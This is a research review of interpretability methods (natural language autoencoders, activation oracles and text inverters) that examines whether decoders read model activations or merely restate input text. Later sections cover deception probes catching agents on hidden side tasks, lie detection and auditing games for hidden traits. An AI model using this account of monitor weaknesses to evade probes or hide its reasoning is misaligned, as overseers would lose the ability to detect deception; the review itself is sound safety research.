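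In one example, a passage of Korean history breaks off in the middle of a name, at "Annals of the Jos". In its description, Claude quotes two headings from the passage, identifies the style as formal historical chronicle, and says that "Jos" has to be completed before the sentence can continue. Anyone who read the passage could say the same. Claude never saw the activation, so it is guessing, as an outside reader, what a model would expect at this point, and the decoder learns to write such guesses. If a later NLA description says that the target model "expects" something, the decoder may have learned that wording from Claude. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this stage introduces unknown biases, and they observe that the style of Claude's summaries persists through the rest of training.

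The next stage uses reinforcement learning. The decoder has no example answer to imitate, and its reward depends on how well the reconstructor rebuilds the activation. Copying the input should get a high reward, because the reconstructor starts as a copy of the target model's layers up to the one that supplied the activation. When it receives the original text, it can repeat much of the original computation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the objective rewards text for distinguishing one activation from another, not for describing the activation accurately. Details of the input are an obvious way to distinguish activations.

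Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this failure, which they call input inversion. They found that the descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the input, but report that quotation does not dominate. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how much their own NLAs for Qwen3-8B quote. Descriptions from the standard version, which reads one activation, shared an average of 2.8 consecutive tokens with the source text. The average was 11.2 for a version that reads the activations at 12 consecutive positions.

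### Does a length limit prevent input inversion?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that full inversion is impossible because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and they train on activations from longer contexts. They add that, with so little room, describing the target model's internal processing may help reconstruction more than quoting the context does. They also concede that inversion could still emerge with enough training.

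The limit prevents a decoder from copying a long context word for word, but the decoder can still restate the text while leaving parts out. Claude's summaries from the first stage cover contexts of any length in at most 200 words. A 500-token restatement has room for the topic, the genre, the main names and the last few sentences in full.

Reconstruction does not require the whole text either. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the input and no description. It accounted for 64% of the variance in the activations, compared with about 80% for their 12-position NLA. Those 12 tokens would take up less than 3% of a 500-token description. Bazzani and Mossing warn that an NLA could quote the input to pass much of the activation to the reconstructor without describing it in a way that helps a reader, but based on their evaluation scores, they do not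 think this is currently a major problem.

The errors in NLA descriptions also suggest that much of their content is a loose restatement of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the input's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that false claims were usually related to the subject. One description of a text on Korean historical records named a real chronicle from the period, which the text did not mention. A decoder would make this kind of mistake if it recovered the gist and filled in details it had learned in training.

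More training may shift descriptions further towards whatever helps reconstruction. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, every evaluation improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, but two then declined while the reconstruction reward kept rising. One measured whether the descriptions revealed the period in which a book was written, and the other whether they mentioned a plausible method for solving a maths problem. One possible explanation, which Bazzani and Mossing suggest but did not test directly, is that content useful to the reconstructor replaced content useful to an auditor. They also name verbatim repetition of the context as a degenerate solution to the NLA objective.

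Training against confabulation can strengthen the incentive to restate the input. Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for 50 more rounds with an extra reward from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which checked each description against the preceding text and sampled continuations. The judge was instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, because it can't check them. Claims about the text became considerably more accurate, but the NLAs became worse at reporting concepts injected into the activations, one of the few tests where the answer is not in the text. They did not get meaningfully worse on the other tests, including one that asks for a secret word, so the evidence that this reward made descriptions restate the input more is weak.

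A decoder trained as an NLA can also report information that isn't in the input text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports applying NLA decoders, without retraining, to models fine-tuned to hint at different secret words. When three of these models read identical text, the decoder gave a different answer for each, and text inversion cannot explain the differences.

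### Questions that the text does not settle

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to remove the incentive to restate the input by changing the training questions. They argue that Pan and colleagues' questions ask for details of a complicated prompt that are often hard to retrieve from activations. Such questions encourage little beyond text inversion, and they may teach the oracle to guess when the answer is missing from the activations. The questions are also about what the prompt says rather than how the target model reasons about it.

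The replacement questions use the target model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the whole chain, splits it into an earlier and a later part, and writes a question about the later part. It is instructed to choose a question that is hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from the activations on that text. For example, the earlier part might end just before the target model reconsiders one of its steps, and the question might be which step it will reconsider. The activations may already encode this even though the earlier text doesn't mention it.

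To measure the effect, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of eleven tests scored so that guessing earns about zero. Replacing Pan and colleagues' questions with the new ones, with no other changes, raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. The full recipe also supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, injected them at twice the strength, and used the target model's own reasoning instead of web text for nearby-token prediction. It reached 0.435, so the new questions alone account for about a third of the total gain.

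The change from web text addresses a weakness in the original task. The forum version of *Building Better Activation Oracles* explains that one can predict how a web page continues from the text so far, without knowing much about what the target model is thinking. When the target model wrote the continuation, its internal state at that point matters more to what follows. But this change alone raised the score only from 0.244 to 0.274. Bauer and colleagues warn that an oracle can keep getting better at predicting nearby tokens by fitting surface statistics, without improving at anything else.

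They describe the overall gains in capability as marginal and the gains in ease of use as substantial. The new oracles give more specific answers and hallucinate less. But the hallucination score averages four tests, including one on identifying the subject of a problem and one on extracting numbers from an equation. Better text inversion would improve the results on both of these. A higher AObench score therefore doesn't show that an oracle does less text inversion, even though Bauer and colleagues designed the benchmark with text inversion in mind.

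An oracle may also correctly answer a question that is hard to answer from the text without having read the target model's internal state. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target, so if it recovers the earlier reasoning, it may notice the same doubtful step and predict that the target will go back to it. An answer that Sonnet rates as hard to infer could be easy for a model that tends to reason like the target.

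The activations may not contain the answers to some of the questions. Sonnet works from the text, so it has to guess what the activations contain. A language model also normally picks each token with some randomness, so the later reasoning may depend on choices made after the split. Training still rewards the oracle for giving the specific answer that turned out to be right, which could teach it to guess. Bauer and colleagues found the same fault in the older questions.

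Bauer and colleagues also tried rewarding good answers directly, through reinforcement learning with a language model as judge. One criterion was a swap test, which checks whether the oracle's answer changes when it receives activations from a meaningfully different context. An oracle that only recovers the input text also passes this test, because a different context gives it different text to recover. This training improved some scores and worsened others, and the researchers had trouble getting the judge to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

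A more direct check is to train a model on the same questions, giving it the preceding text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues did this once, early in the project, and the text-only model performed about as well as the oracle. They report the result in a footnote and say they are too unsure of it to present it as strong evidence. They also point out that the text-only model, being a copy of the target, could recreate the same activations as it reads the text. They write that if the result held on every task, oracles would be no better than the text-only model for monitoring, but would still be useful for asking what a particular activation contains or for auditing other models.

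## Baselines that see the text and not the activations

Bauer and colleagues ran an early input-only baseline, in which a model received the preceding text instead of the activations. This kind of baseline is the most direct control for text inversion. If a model with only the text answers as well as the decoder, the decoder's score is no evidence that the decoder read anything more than the text.

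### How the comparison works

Suppose researchers want to test whether a decoder can tell from activations which currency a country uses. They run the target model on a text that names the United States, save the activations, and give them to the decoder with a question about the currency. For the baseline, they ask the decoder the same question, give it the text in place of the activations, and score the answers the same way. The baseline can recognise the country and recall the dollar, but it has no access to anything the target model recalled while reading.

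Comparing a decoder with a text-only baseline is informative only if the two differ solely in whether they receive activations or text. Otherwise, the decoder can win because the baseline had less text, a weaker model to read it, a stricter limit on its answers or fewer attempts.

### Six relations

Li and colleagues ran this comparison on questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate decoders. Each item has a subject, a relation and an object, such as the United States, its currency and the dollar, and the task is to produce the object. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct each served as both target model and decoder. The decoder trained by Pan and colleagues' method received one layer's activations for every token, while Patchscopes received the activation of a single token. Li and colleagues averaged both over layers 1 to 15. The baseline was the ordinary model with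 the text and the question. An answer counted as correct if the right object appeared anywhere in the first 20 tokens. The results for Llama were:

| Relation | Items | Trained decoder | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Food and country | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete and position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Athlete and sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
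| Product and company | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Star and constellation | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

On Ministral the averages were 0.61 for the trained decoder, 0.27 for Patchscopes and 0.68 for text only.

The tie on Llama depends partly on how one averages the scores. Li and colleagues give each relation equal weight, so the 36 questions about food count as much as the 1,344 about athletes' positions. If every question counts equally, the trained decoder scores about 0.71 on Llama and the baseline 0.66. On Ministral the baseline stays ahead, 0.69 to 0.66.

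The decoder's lead on Llama comes from the two athlete relations, where its advantage is statistically significant. The activations might have contained something useful about athletes, but on Ministral the decoder leads by only 0.59 to 0.57 for positions and trails the baseline by 0.78 to 0.83 for sports. Training is a simpler explanation for the lead on Llama. The decoder had practised giving short answers, whereas an untrained model often begins with a preamble and may use up its 20 tokens before it names the sport. Li and colleagues raise this problem for other models in their study that answer from text. Comparing the decoder with a baseline that had the same practice would show how much of the lead remains.

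### What a tie shows

Li and colleagues correctly conclude from these results that the task does not require privileged information. A model without access to the activations reached 0.64, so the same score from a decoder cannot support the claim that the decoder read the target model's knowledge.

A tie does not show that the decoder worked from recovered text. Llama was both the target model and the decoder, so a decoder that faithfully read what the target model had recalled would also have scored about 0.64. For example, if Llama knows the constellations of 43% of the stars, a perfect report of its knowledge will be right about 43% of the time. Li and colleagues expected a decoder with privileged knowledge to score higher than the baseline, but that seems possible only if the model recalls things while reading that it fails to recall when asked.

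Two methods with the same average accuracy can also be right on different items. If each is right on 64% of items, both could be right on as few as 28%. Li and colleagues use McNemar's test, which compares the number of items that only the first method gets right with the number that only the second gets right, so a hundred of each would show no difference. Conditional probing avoids this problem by giving the text to both readers, which tests whether a decoder that ties with the text on average improves on it when the two are combined.

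A low score for the decoder also doesn't show that the activations lack the answer. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it got none of the currency questions right, although it scored 0.85 on them from text. A Llama decoder scored 0.79 from Llama's activations, so the information was there and Ministral had failed to extract it. According to Li and colleagues, such questions can only test whether the target model's processing has removed information about the input, not whether it has added any.

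A text baseline matters less when the goal is to compare activation decoders with each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can concede that a model with the full input would do well on their evaluations, because they use those evaluations to compare natural language autoencoders (NLAs), mainly at different stages of training, and not to show that NLAs do something other methods cannot.

They also have a reason to prefer an NLA even where a text reader is more accurate. They want to know what the target model had inferred at a given moment, rather than what a careful reader could infer from the whole transcript, and they speculate that a decoder that sees only a single activation adds fewer inferences of its own.

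This explains why a baseline's higher score need not count against an NLA, but it does not make the NLA's correct answers evidence about the target model. Better evidence would come from cases where the decoder leaves out something that the text implies but the target model demonstrably failed to infer.

### How much text the baseline gets

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, by Jakkli and colleagues, tests whether an activation oracle can explain why a reasoning model backtracks, or abandons a step and tries something else. The researchers generated 2,000 chains of thought on arithmetic problems with Qwen3-32B and had a language model flag where Qwen backtracked. They selected points where the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. In one case, the oracle received activations from only the tokens "-4006." and had to say why Qwen was about to reconsider.

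About 10% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. After the researchers removed the cases where a language model could also answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained, or roughly 100 of 2,300 turning points.

The remaining 5% is only a rough estimate of how often the oracle read more than text. Some of the discarded answers may have come from the target model's computations, since an answer that can be inferred from the text may also be present in the activation. The oracle, as a copy of the target model, may also have inferred some of the remaining answers from recovered text where the filtering model failed to.

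Jakkli and colleagues also ran two baselines on 181 cases. One received only the tokens whose activations the oracle had received, and got none right. The other also received the user's problem, and got 51 right, or 28%. The oracle did better than both, but it is right only about 10% of the time overall, so the selection of these cases probably favoured it.

Even the stronger baseline lacked the chain of thought between the problem and the turning point, where the reason for backtracking would normally be. Attention can carry that reasoning forward to the tokens the oracle reads, so an oracle that only recovered the earlier text could beat both baselines. A follow-up in which the researchers edited the earlier reasoning also suggests that the correct answers mostly restate nearby keywords.

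The same problem affects two smaller results. The oracle chose the correct reason for a change of course from four options on 66% of 15 questions, against 47% for a language model that received only the words at that point, such as ". Wait". The oracle also predicted neighbouring tokens in a chain of thought better than a model given the same few words. Its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 38% against 29.8% for the next tokens and 45% against 19.5% for the previous ones. The lead was much larger on previous tokens, where the task is to recover earlier text.

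Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* that hiding the beginning of a chain of thought from every method puts text baselines at a disadvantage. A probe can still use what the later activations preserve of the hidden text, but a model that reads text cannot see any of it. A fair baseline gets all the text that could have influenced the activation through attention, including the system prompt.

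Researchers can also put the decoder at a disadvantage by giving it activations from too few tokens. Bauer and colleagues point out that the reason for backtracking may be spread over tens of tokens, so one activation may contain little of it. On a backtracking task with Qwen3-8B, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the final token's activation, and 2.10 when it received those of the last 50 tokens. The baseline was Qwen3-8B with the full text. The oracle scored below it with one token, matched it at about 20, and scored above it at 50. Bauer and colleagues therefore recommend giving an oracle at least 20 tokens of activations, and trying several window lengths before comparing it with a text baseline.

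This result is better evidence for the oracle than its leads over the short-text baselines, because this baseline had all the text. It still doesn't show that the oracle read the target model's reasons, because the oracle was trained extensively to answer questions and the baseline was an ordinary copy of Qwen3-8B. In the early check, where the text-only model had the same training as the oracle, the two did about equally well. A score of 2.10 out of 5 is also low, so at best the oracle was wrong less often than the baseline.

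### Which model reads the text

Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts about a text that Qwen3-8B picks up but can't or won't report. They asked it to judge the age group of a blog's author, the era a book was written in, and the native language of an English essay's writer. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. Qwen3-8B answered 32 wordings of each question, once from the document and once from an NLA's descriptions of activations at four to eight places in the document. It was more accurate from the descriptions with almost every wording.

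Here a decoder beats a text baseline that uses the same model and the whole text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate without any descriptions, reading only the documents, than Qwen3-8B was with the descriptions. An auditor with access to Opus 4.8 would therefore learn little about these attributes from the NLA. An auditor needs the best available text reader as a baseline, whereas a researcher who wants to know what Qwen3-8B represents needs a baseline no more capable than Qwen3-8B.

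Even for the researcher, the match is imperfect. The NLA's decoder began as Qwen3-8B but was then trained on Claude Sonnet 4.6's analyses of other texts, so unlike the baseline, it had been trained to describe texts. Qwen3-8B also received eight descriptions for each place in the document, 32 to 64 in total. Bazzani and Mossing interpret the result as latent knowledge, which the model has but does not report when asked, and they may well be right. To rule out the alternative, one could train another copy of Qwen3-8B to write the same kind of descriptions from the text and see whether they help as much.

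Training a method can change the result more than giving it access to activations. Ivanova and colleagues built nine tasks on chains of thought, such as predicting whether Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens or whether it copied its answer from a hint. They compared probes on activations with two methods that use only the text: GPT-5.2 and a much simpler classifier based on TF-IDF. TF-IDF represents a text by its word counts, with less weight on words that are common across texts, and the classifier learns which words go with which label.

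The trained classifiers beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks, and much of this advantage probably came from their training. For the task about when reasoning stops, they learned from 46,160 labelled examples, while GPT-5.2 had a description of the task and at most a handful of examples. TF-IDF, which receives only text, was among the best methods on test data that differed from the training data. If Ivanova and colleagues had tested only probes and GPT-5.2, the classifiers' advantage would have looked like a benefit of reading activations.

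A later paper on the same testbed, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (2026), reports that classifiers, language models that read the text, and an AI agent with interpretability tools each perform best on different tasks. Human reviewers and carefully prompted language models often do no better than chance. These tasks therefore leave a decoder plenty of room to beat a text baseline, but activation oracles have not yet clearly done so. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles specifically on Ivanova and colleagues' tasks, the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly exceeded them.

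A text reader's own knowledge can also strengthen the baseline. In a retrospective on a lie-detection competition, the research group EleutherAI reports that a small judge model that saw only text worked well on most forms of deception by much larger models. The judge used its own knowledge as a stand-in for the suspect model's, which fails when the suspect has learned something the judge has not.

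### Answer length, attempts and thresholds

Li and colleagues gave Patchscopes an advantage over the baseline by allowing it more attempts at each item. They inserted the activation at each layer of the decoder in turn, which produced one output per layer (32 for Llama), and counted the item as correct if any output contained the answer. The trained decoder and the baseline had one output each.

Extra attempts matter most when there are few plausible answers. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right, 32 independent guesses have an 81% chance of including the right answer (1 − 0.95³²). Outputs from neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real benefit is smaller, but it is large enough to change the ranking of methods. When Li and colleagues used only one source layer and one target layer, Patchscopes scored at most 0.22 on any relation. The extra attempts therefore inflated its average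 of 0.38, which was still well below the baseline.

The 20-token limit biases the comparison in the opposite direction by penalizing models that explain before they answer. A fairer procedure would ask every method for the answer alone, or let each one finish its response and have a judge extract the answer.

On yes-or-no questions, a method can rank cases well and still have chance-level accuracy because it nearly always gives the same answer. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often default to "No". On a test for sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance, but its AUC was 0.83. This means that a randomly chosen sycophantic case scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

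Text readers have similar biases. On the task of predicting when reasoning stops, GPT-5.2 predicted that Qwen3-32B was about to finish in at least 93% of the cases in Ivanova and colleagues' harder setting, although it was about to finish in only half of them. Comparing a decoder's AUC with a baseline's accuracy would make the decoder look better than it should, and comparing the decoder's accuracy with the baseline's AUC would be just as misleading.

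### Removing the text as well

An input-only baseline removes the activations but keeps the text. A stricter control removes both, leaving the decoder with only the question. If the decoder still answers correctly, it used its own knowledge or a cue in the question.

Jakkli and colleagues used both controls on topics that the Chinese government censors. Qwen3-32B has learned facts about these topics but refuses to discuss them or gives false answers, so an oracle that could find those facts in its activations would be valuable to an auditor. The researchers asked the target model about the persecution of Falun Gong, the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the detention camps for Uyghurs, then asked the oracle whether the model was hiding information, and what. The oracle distinguished these topics from harmless ones every time, but it could do this just by recognising the topic.

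An ordinary copy of Qwen given the transcript but no activations did about as well as the oracle on most prompts, and on the Uyghur and Falun Gong prompts it gave more detail about what the model was censoring. Without activations, the oracle revealed censored information more readily, and its answers on Falun Gong and Tiananmen were sometimes better. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen and has the same factual knowledge, and Jakkli and colleagues suggest that training it to answer questions about hidden information made it censor less.

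The test covers only three prompts, too few to show how common the problem is, but it does show that an oracle's answer can be true, detailed and apparently secret without coming from the activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends running oracles without activations as a standard check. This check needs no second model or additional training, but it can't detect text inversion, because a decoder without activations has no text to recover.

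### What activations add to a strong text reader

Researchers who train probes to detect deception have made this comparison more often than those who build decoders. A probe outputs a score rather than a description, but the comparison still measures how much access to the activations helps. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025), Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim propose judging probes by how much they improve monitoring, and they compare existing probes directly with a capable monitor that reads only text.

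In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled for whether they contain a knowing falsehood. They tested the probes on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task while working for a user. On one benchmark, the best probe reached an AUC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest text monitor. On another, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. Using activations therefore added at most one percentage point. Cost may be the stronger argument for the probes, because the text monitors are orders of magnitude more expensive to run.

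Even this small lead may be partly due to the monitors having less text than the agent. They saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, whereas the agent's activations could reflect the instructions about the side task. But detecting those instructions would not have been enough to score well, because Hollinsworth and colleagues counted every step before the agent began the side task as innocent, even though the agent already had its instructions by then.

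The probes had a much larger advantage when the text was not enough to tell whether a model was lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other as a lie. With the reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, but a probe still separated them with an AUC of 99.5%. They note that earlier comparisons between probes and text monitors gave mixed results, and EleutherAI also found that how well probes performed depended heavily on the situation.

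For decoders, the closest equivalent is *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests whether activation-based tools, including NLAs, help predict how an edit to the prompt will change a model's behaviour. None of the three tools improved predictions over using the transcript alone, for either of the two main target models. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight, without success.

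The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit would change. But they explicitly said that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The predictor had to guess the cause from a concept's appearance near the behaviour, and most of these hints were noisy or already evident from the transcript. Another possible reason, Bazzani and Mossing suggest, is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done under different conditions.

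The same kinds of tools gave a clear advantage in auditing games, where researchers fine-tune a model to have a narrow hidden trait and investigators try to discover it. The transcript may contain no trace of the trait, so even a perfect reader of the text might not find it.

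## Reconstructing the text first and answering from it

A baseline that reads the original text has an easier task than a decoder, which must work from the activations. A tie between them shows that the text is enough to answer the questions, but not that enough of it can be recovered from those activations. The exact recovery that Nikolaou and colleagues achieved does not show this either, because their algorithm reruns the target model to test its guesses. Li and colleagues addressed the question by using two models, one that turns the activations back into text and another that answers questions from that text alone.

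### How the two-stage test works

Li and colleagues saved activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained inverters, models that receive activations and write out the text that produced them. The training texts were 8.8 million web passages from the MS MARCO collection. One inverter, a fine-tuned copy of Llama, received activations from every token. Two others received only the last token's activation, one trained from Llama and the other from T5-Base, a much smaller model.

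Li and colleagues then reconstructed text from the activations for the six relations, such as countries and their currencies, on which they had compared decoders with a text baseline. Two versions of Llama answered from the reconstructed text alone. One was the ordinary model, and the other was a question-trained reader, which was trained on the same questions as the decoder but with text in place of activations. They scored the answers as before, with the same 20-token limit.

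### Results with every position

With activations from every token, the reconstructions were nearly verbatim. They scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with the original. In one example, the only change to "is the sister of Percy Snow and Eric Snow" was an extra "this" at the beginning. The scores were:

| Relation | Trained decoder | Question-trained reader | Ordinary reader |
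|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Food and country | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Athlete and position | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Athlete and sport | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Product and company | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Star and constellation | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Both readers did at least as well as the decoder on currencies, so recovered text could account for the decoder's entire score there. The ordinary reader also matched or beat the decoder on food, products and stars. On every relation, this reader's score from the recovered text was within 0.01 of its score from the original text.

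For sports, by contrast, the decoder scored 0.84 and the question-trained reader only 0.39. This 45-point gap overstates how much of the decoder's score text can't explain, because the ordinary reader scored 0.76 from the same reconstructions, so the text supports at least that much. The question-trained reader's low score probably comes from a side effect of fine-tuning, which Li and colleagues do not explain. When they repeated the experiment with Ministral, the gap shrank to one point, with the decoder scoring 0.78, the question-trained reader 0.77 and the ordinary reader 0.83.

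The Llama decoder still leads the ordinary reader by 8 points, or about 87 of 1,088 questions. Errors in the reconstructions can't be the cause, because the ordinary reader did no better with the original text. The 20-token limit may have hurt the ordinary reader, but the question-trained reader had practised answering and still did worse than the ordinary one on five of the six relations. Another possibility is that the target model had already recalled the athlete's sport by layer 15 and the decoder read it there, though it would then be odd that the Ministral decoder had no such lead.

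Athletes' positions are a better candidate for information beyond the text. The decoder beat both readers on Llama, and on Ministral it scored 0.59 against 0.40 and 0.55. All four differences are statistically significant. The target model may retrieve some positions while processing the text that it fails to output when asked. However, the decoder's lead over the better reader is only 8 points on Llama and 4 on Ministral, and its fine-tuning could also explain that lead.

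### Results with a single activation

Reconstructions from one activation were much worse, with BLEU scores of 13 for T5 and 6 for Llama. They usually kept the sentence structure but lost the details. From "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005", T5 produced "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005" and Llama produced "The team moved to their new stadium at Toyota Center in 2007".

Here Li and colleagues compared inversion with Patchscopes, which also reads one activation. They ran Patchscopes with its usual 32 attempts per item and also with a single attempt, which is fairer because inversion gets only one. The inversion scores below are for the ordinary reader.

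| Relation | Patchscopes, up to 32 attempts | Patchscopes, one attempt | T5 inverter | Llama inverter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Food and country | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Athlete and position | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Athlete and sport | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Product and company | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Star and constellation | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

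With one attempt each, inversion did better on everything except stars, where both methods almost always failed. When both methods used a single layer, inversion almost always beat Patchscopes, but it did not always beat the trained decoder, which scored 0.83 on sports from layer 15 alone. Li and colleagues' claim that inversion always wins in the single-layer setting is therefore too strong.

The 32-attempt scores are also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same Patchscopes jobs one after another instead of in parallel, the average score rose from 0.38 to 0.49, and the sports score rose from 0.73 to 0.86. So whether inversion matches Patchscopes on half of the relations depends partly on which run one uses.

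A reconstruction with the wrong names can still support correct answers, probably because many questions depend only on the kind of thing named. Pizza Hut Park was a soccer stadium, so a reader asked which sport the sentence concerns could answer correctly from T5's "Emirates Stadium", though Llama's "Toyota Center" would suggest basketball. Questions about constellations depend on the particular star, which would explain their score of 0.05. Some correct answers may also be guesses, since there are only a few common sports. Li and colleagues do not report how often the reader would be right about these relations with no text.

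### Sufficient does not mean used

These results show that text inversion is enough to achieve most of the trained decoder's performance on these questions, but not that the decoder works this way. Li and colleagues trained the inverter to write out the input, while the decoder learned to answer questions and never had to produce the text.

On Ministral, the decoder scored 0.39 for constellations, while the question-trained reader scored 0.60 from reconstructed text and the ordinary reader 0.67. A decoder that recovered the text as completely as the inverter and answered as well as either reader would have scored far higher. This suggests that the decoder either wasn't reconstructing the text and answering from it, or was doing so badly.

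Comparing errors would be a better test of whether a decoder answers from recovered text. If it does, its mistakes should follow the mistakes in that text. For example, given the activation that T5 inverted to "Emirates Stadium", the decoder should tend to place the team in London. Li and colleagues report accuracies and significance tests, which do not show whether the errors coincide.

When a decoder outperforms inversion, this is only weak evidence that it read privileged information, because it may just be better at recovering text. Li and colleagues trained their inverters on web passages and tested them on sentence fragments from another dataset, and they note that inversion usually gets worse outside its training domain. They also stopped training the T5 inverter after two days, before it had converged. Better recovery is possible. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) recovered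 about half the tokens of 16-token Wikipedia passages from a single last-token activation. With longer passages, they recovered fewer of the exact tokens but kept much of the meaning.

A reconstruction might also contain traces of what the target model computed, which could let a reader succeed by using more than the input text. Li and colleagues raise this possibility in a footnote but consider it unlikely, because they trained the inverter to reproduce the text exactly.

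This answer is convincing for activations from every token. The reconstructions are nearly verbatim, which leaves little room for other information. If they did carry much of the target model's own computation, the ordinary reader should have answered better from them than from the original text, but Li and colleagues' reader gained at most 0.01. Bazzani and Mossing did see such an improvement when Qwen3-8B read NLA descriptions instead of the text.

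The answer is weaker with one activation. When an inverter can't recover a word, its training still rewards the most likely guess, and anything in the activation can inform that guess, including facts the target model has recalled. The name "Pizza Hut Park" doesn't reveal that the place is a stadium, yet both inverters replaced it with a sports venue. The rest of the phrase may have suggested a team changing grounds, or the target model may have recognised the stadium. In the second case, the wrong name in the reconstruction would contain information that the target model had computed.

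### Inversion as the method itself

*Faithful Activation Verbalization*, by Zhao and colleagues, uses the same two stages to describe activations rather than as a control. They argue that when a decoder answers a question directly, a wrong answer could mean that it failed to read the information or that it read the information but answered badly. Writing out the recovered text first lets a person check which happened.

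Their system, AVPO, receives one activation from the last token of a text of up to 64 tokens. A small adapter network converts the activation into 64 vectors, which an inverter takes as input in place of words. The inverter always receives the same instruction, "What does this representation encode?", and is never given the question that its output will be used to answer. It first learns to reproduce about 166,000 texts, including news, scientific writing, Wikipedia passages and messages to chatbots.

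Exact reproduction treats every token as equally important, so Zhao and colleagues add a second kind of training. The inverter writes eight reconstructions of each text, and a reward ranks them:

R = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.3A

G and D measure how well another model can answer one question about the gist of the text and one about a detail, using only the reconstruction. A measures the overlap in names and numbers. If S is the set of names and numbers in the source and T is the set in the reconstruction, then

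A = 2|S ∩ T| / (|S| + |T|)

For example, if the source contains Alice, Paris and 2024 and the reconstruction contains Alice and London, they have one item in common, so A = (2 × 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.4. The researchers then use direct preference optimization to train the inverter to prefer the best reconstruction over the worst, and repeat the process for several rounds.

To compare methods, they retrained earlier decoders on questions about the same texts. The scores below average the gist and detail questions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

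| Method | Llama-3.1-8B as target | Mistral-Small-24B as target |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.423 | 0.496 |
| Best question-trained decoder | 0.492 | 0.516 |
| AVPO with a Qwen3-4B inverter, before preference training | 0.389 | 0.411 |
| The same, after preference training | 0.624 | 0.638 |

The inverter therefore went from well below the best question-trained decoder to well above it. Fine-tuning only on the preferred reconstructions, without contrasting them with the rejected ones, had almost no effect. The improvement also matters for Li and colleagues' test, because preference training added no information to the activations, so the information must already have been there when the inverter scored 0.389. Someone comparing that early inverter with a question-trained decoder might have wrongly concluded that the decoder was reading something besides text.

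The comparison favours AVPO in some respects. Qwen3-32B answers from the reconstructions, while the question-trained decoders answer directly and have at most 24 billion parameters. The same Qwen model also grades the answers and supplies the gist and detail rewards during training, so the inverter could have learned to suit it, although its grades correlate at about 0.88 with those of two other strong models. Every method reads only one activation, whereas Bauer and colleagues recommend giving activation oracles at least 20. The answering model was the same before and after preference training, so its size does not explain the improvement from that training, but it might contribute to AVPO's lead over the other decoders.

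### What AVPO can claim to read

Every question in AVPO's training and main evaluation is about the source text, and the grader checks answers against that text. A perfect copy of the input would therefore get the highest possible score. "Faithful" here means accurate about what the target model received rather than about what it computed.

The reward can even discourage content that the target model computed rather than read. Suppose the model is given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and retrieves Texas. A reconstruction that names only Dallas gets A = 1. One that also names Texas gets 2/3 because Texas isn't in the source, even though an auditor looking for the intermediate step would want that word. When Li and colleagues tested their reconstruct-then-answer method on invented people, whose details only the target model had learned, it scored zero on every question.

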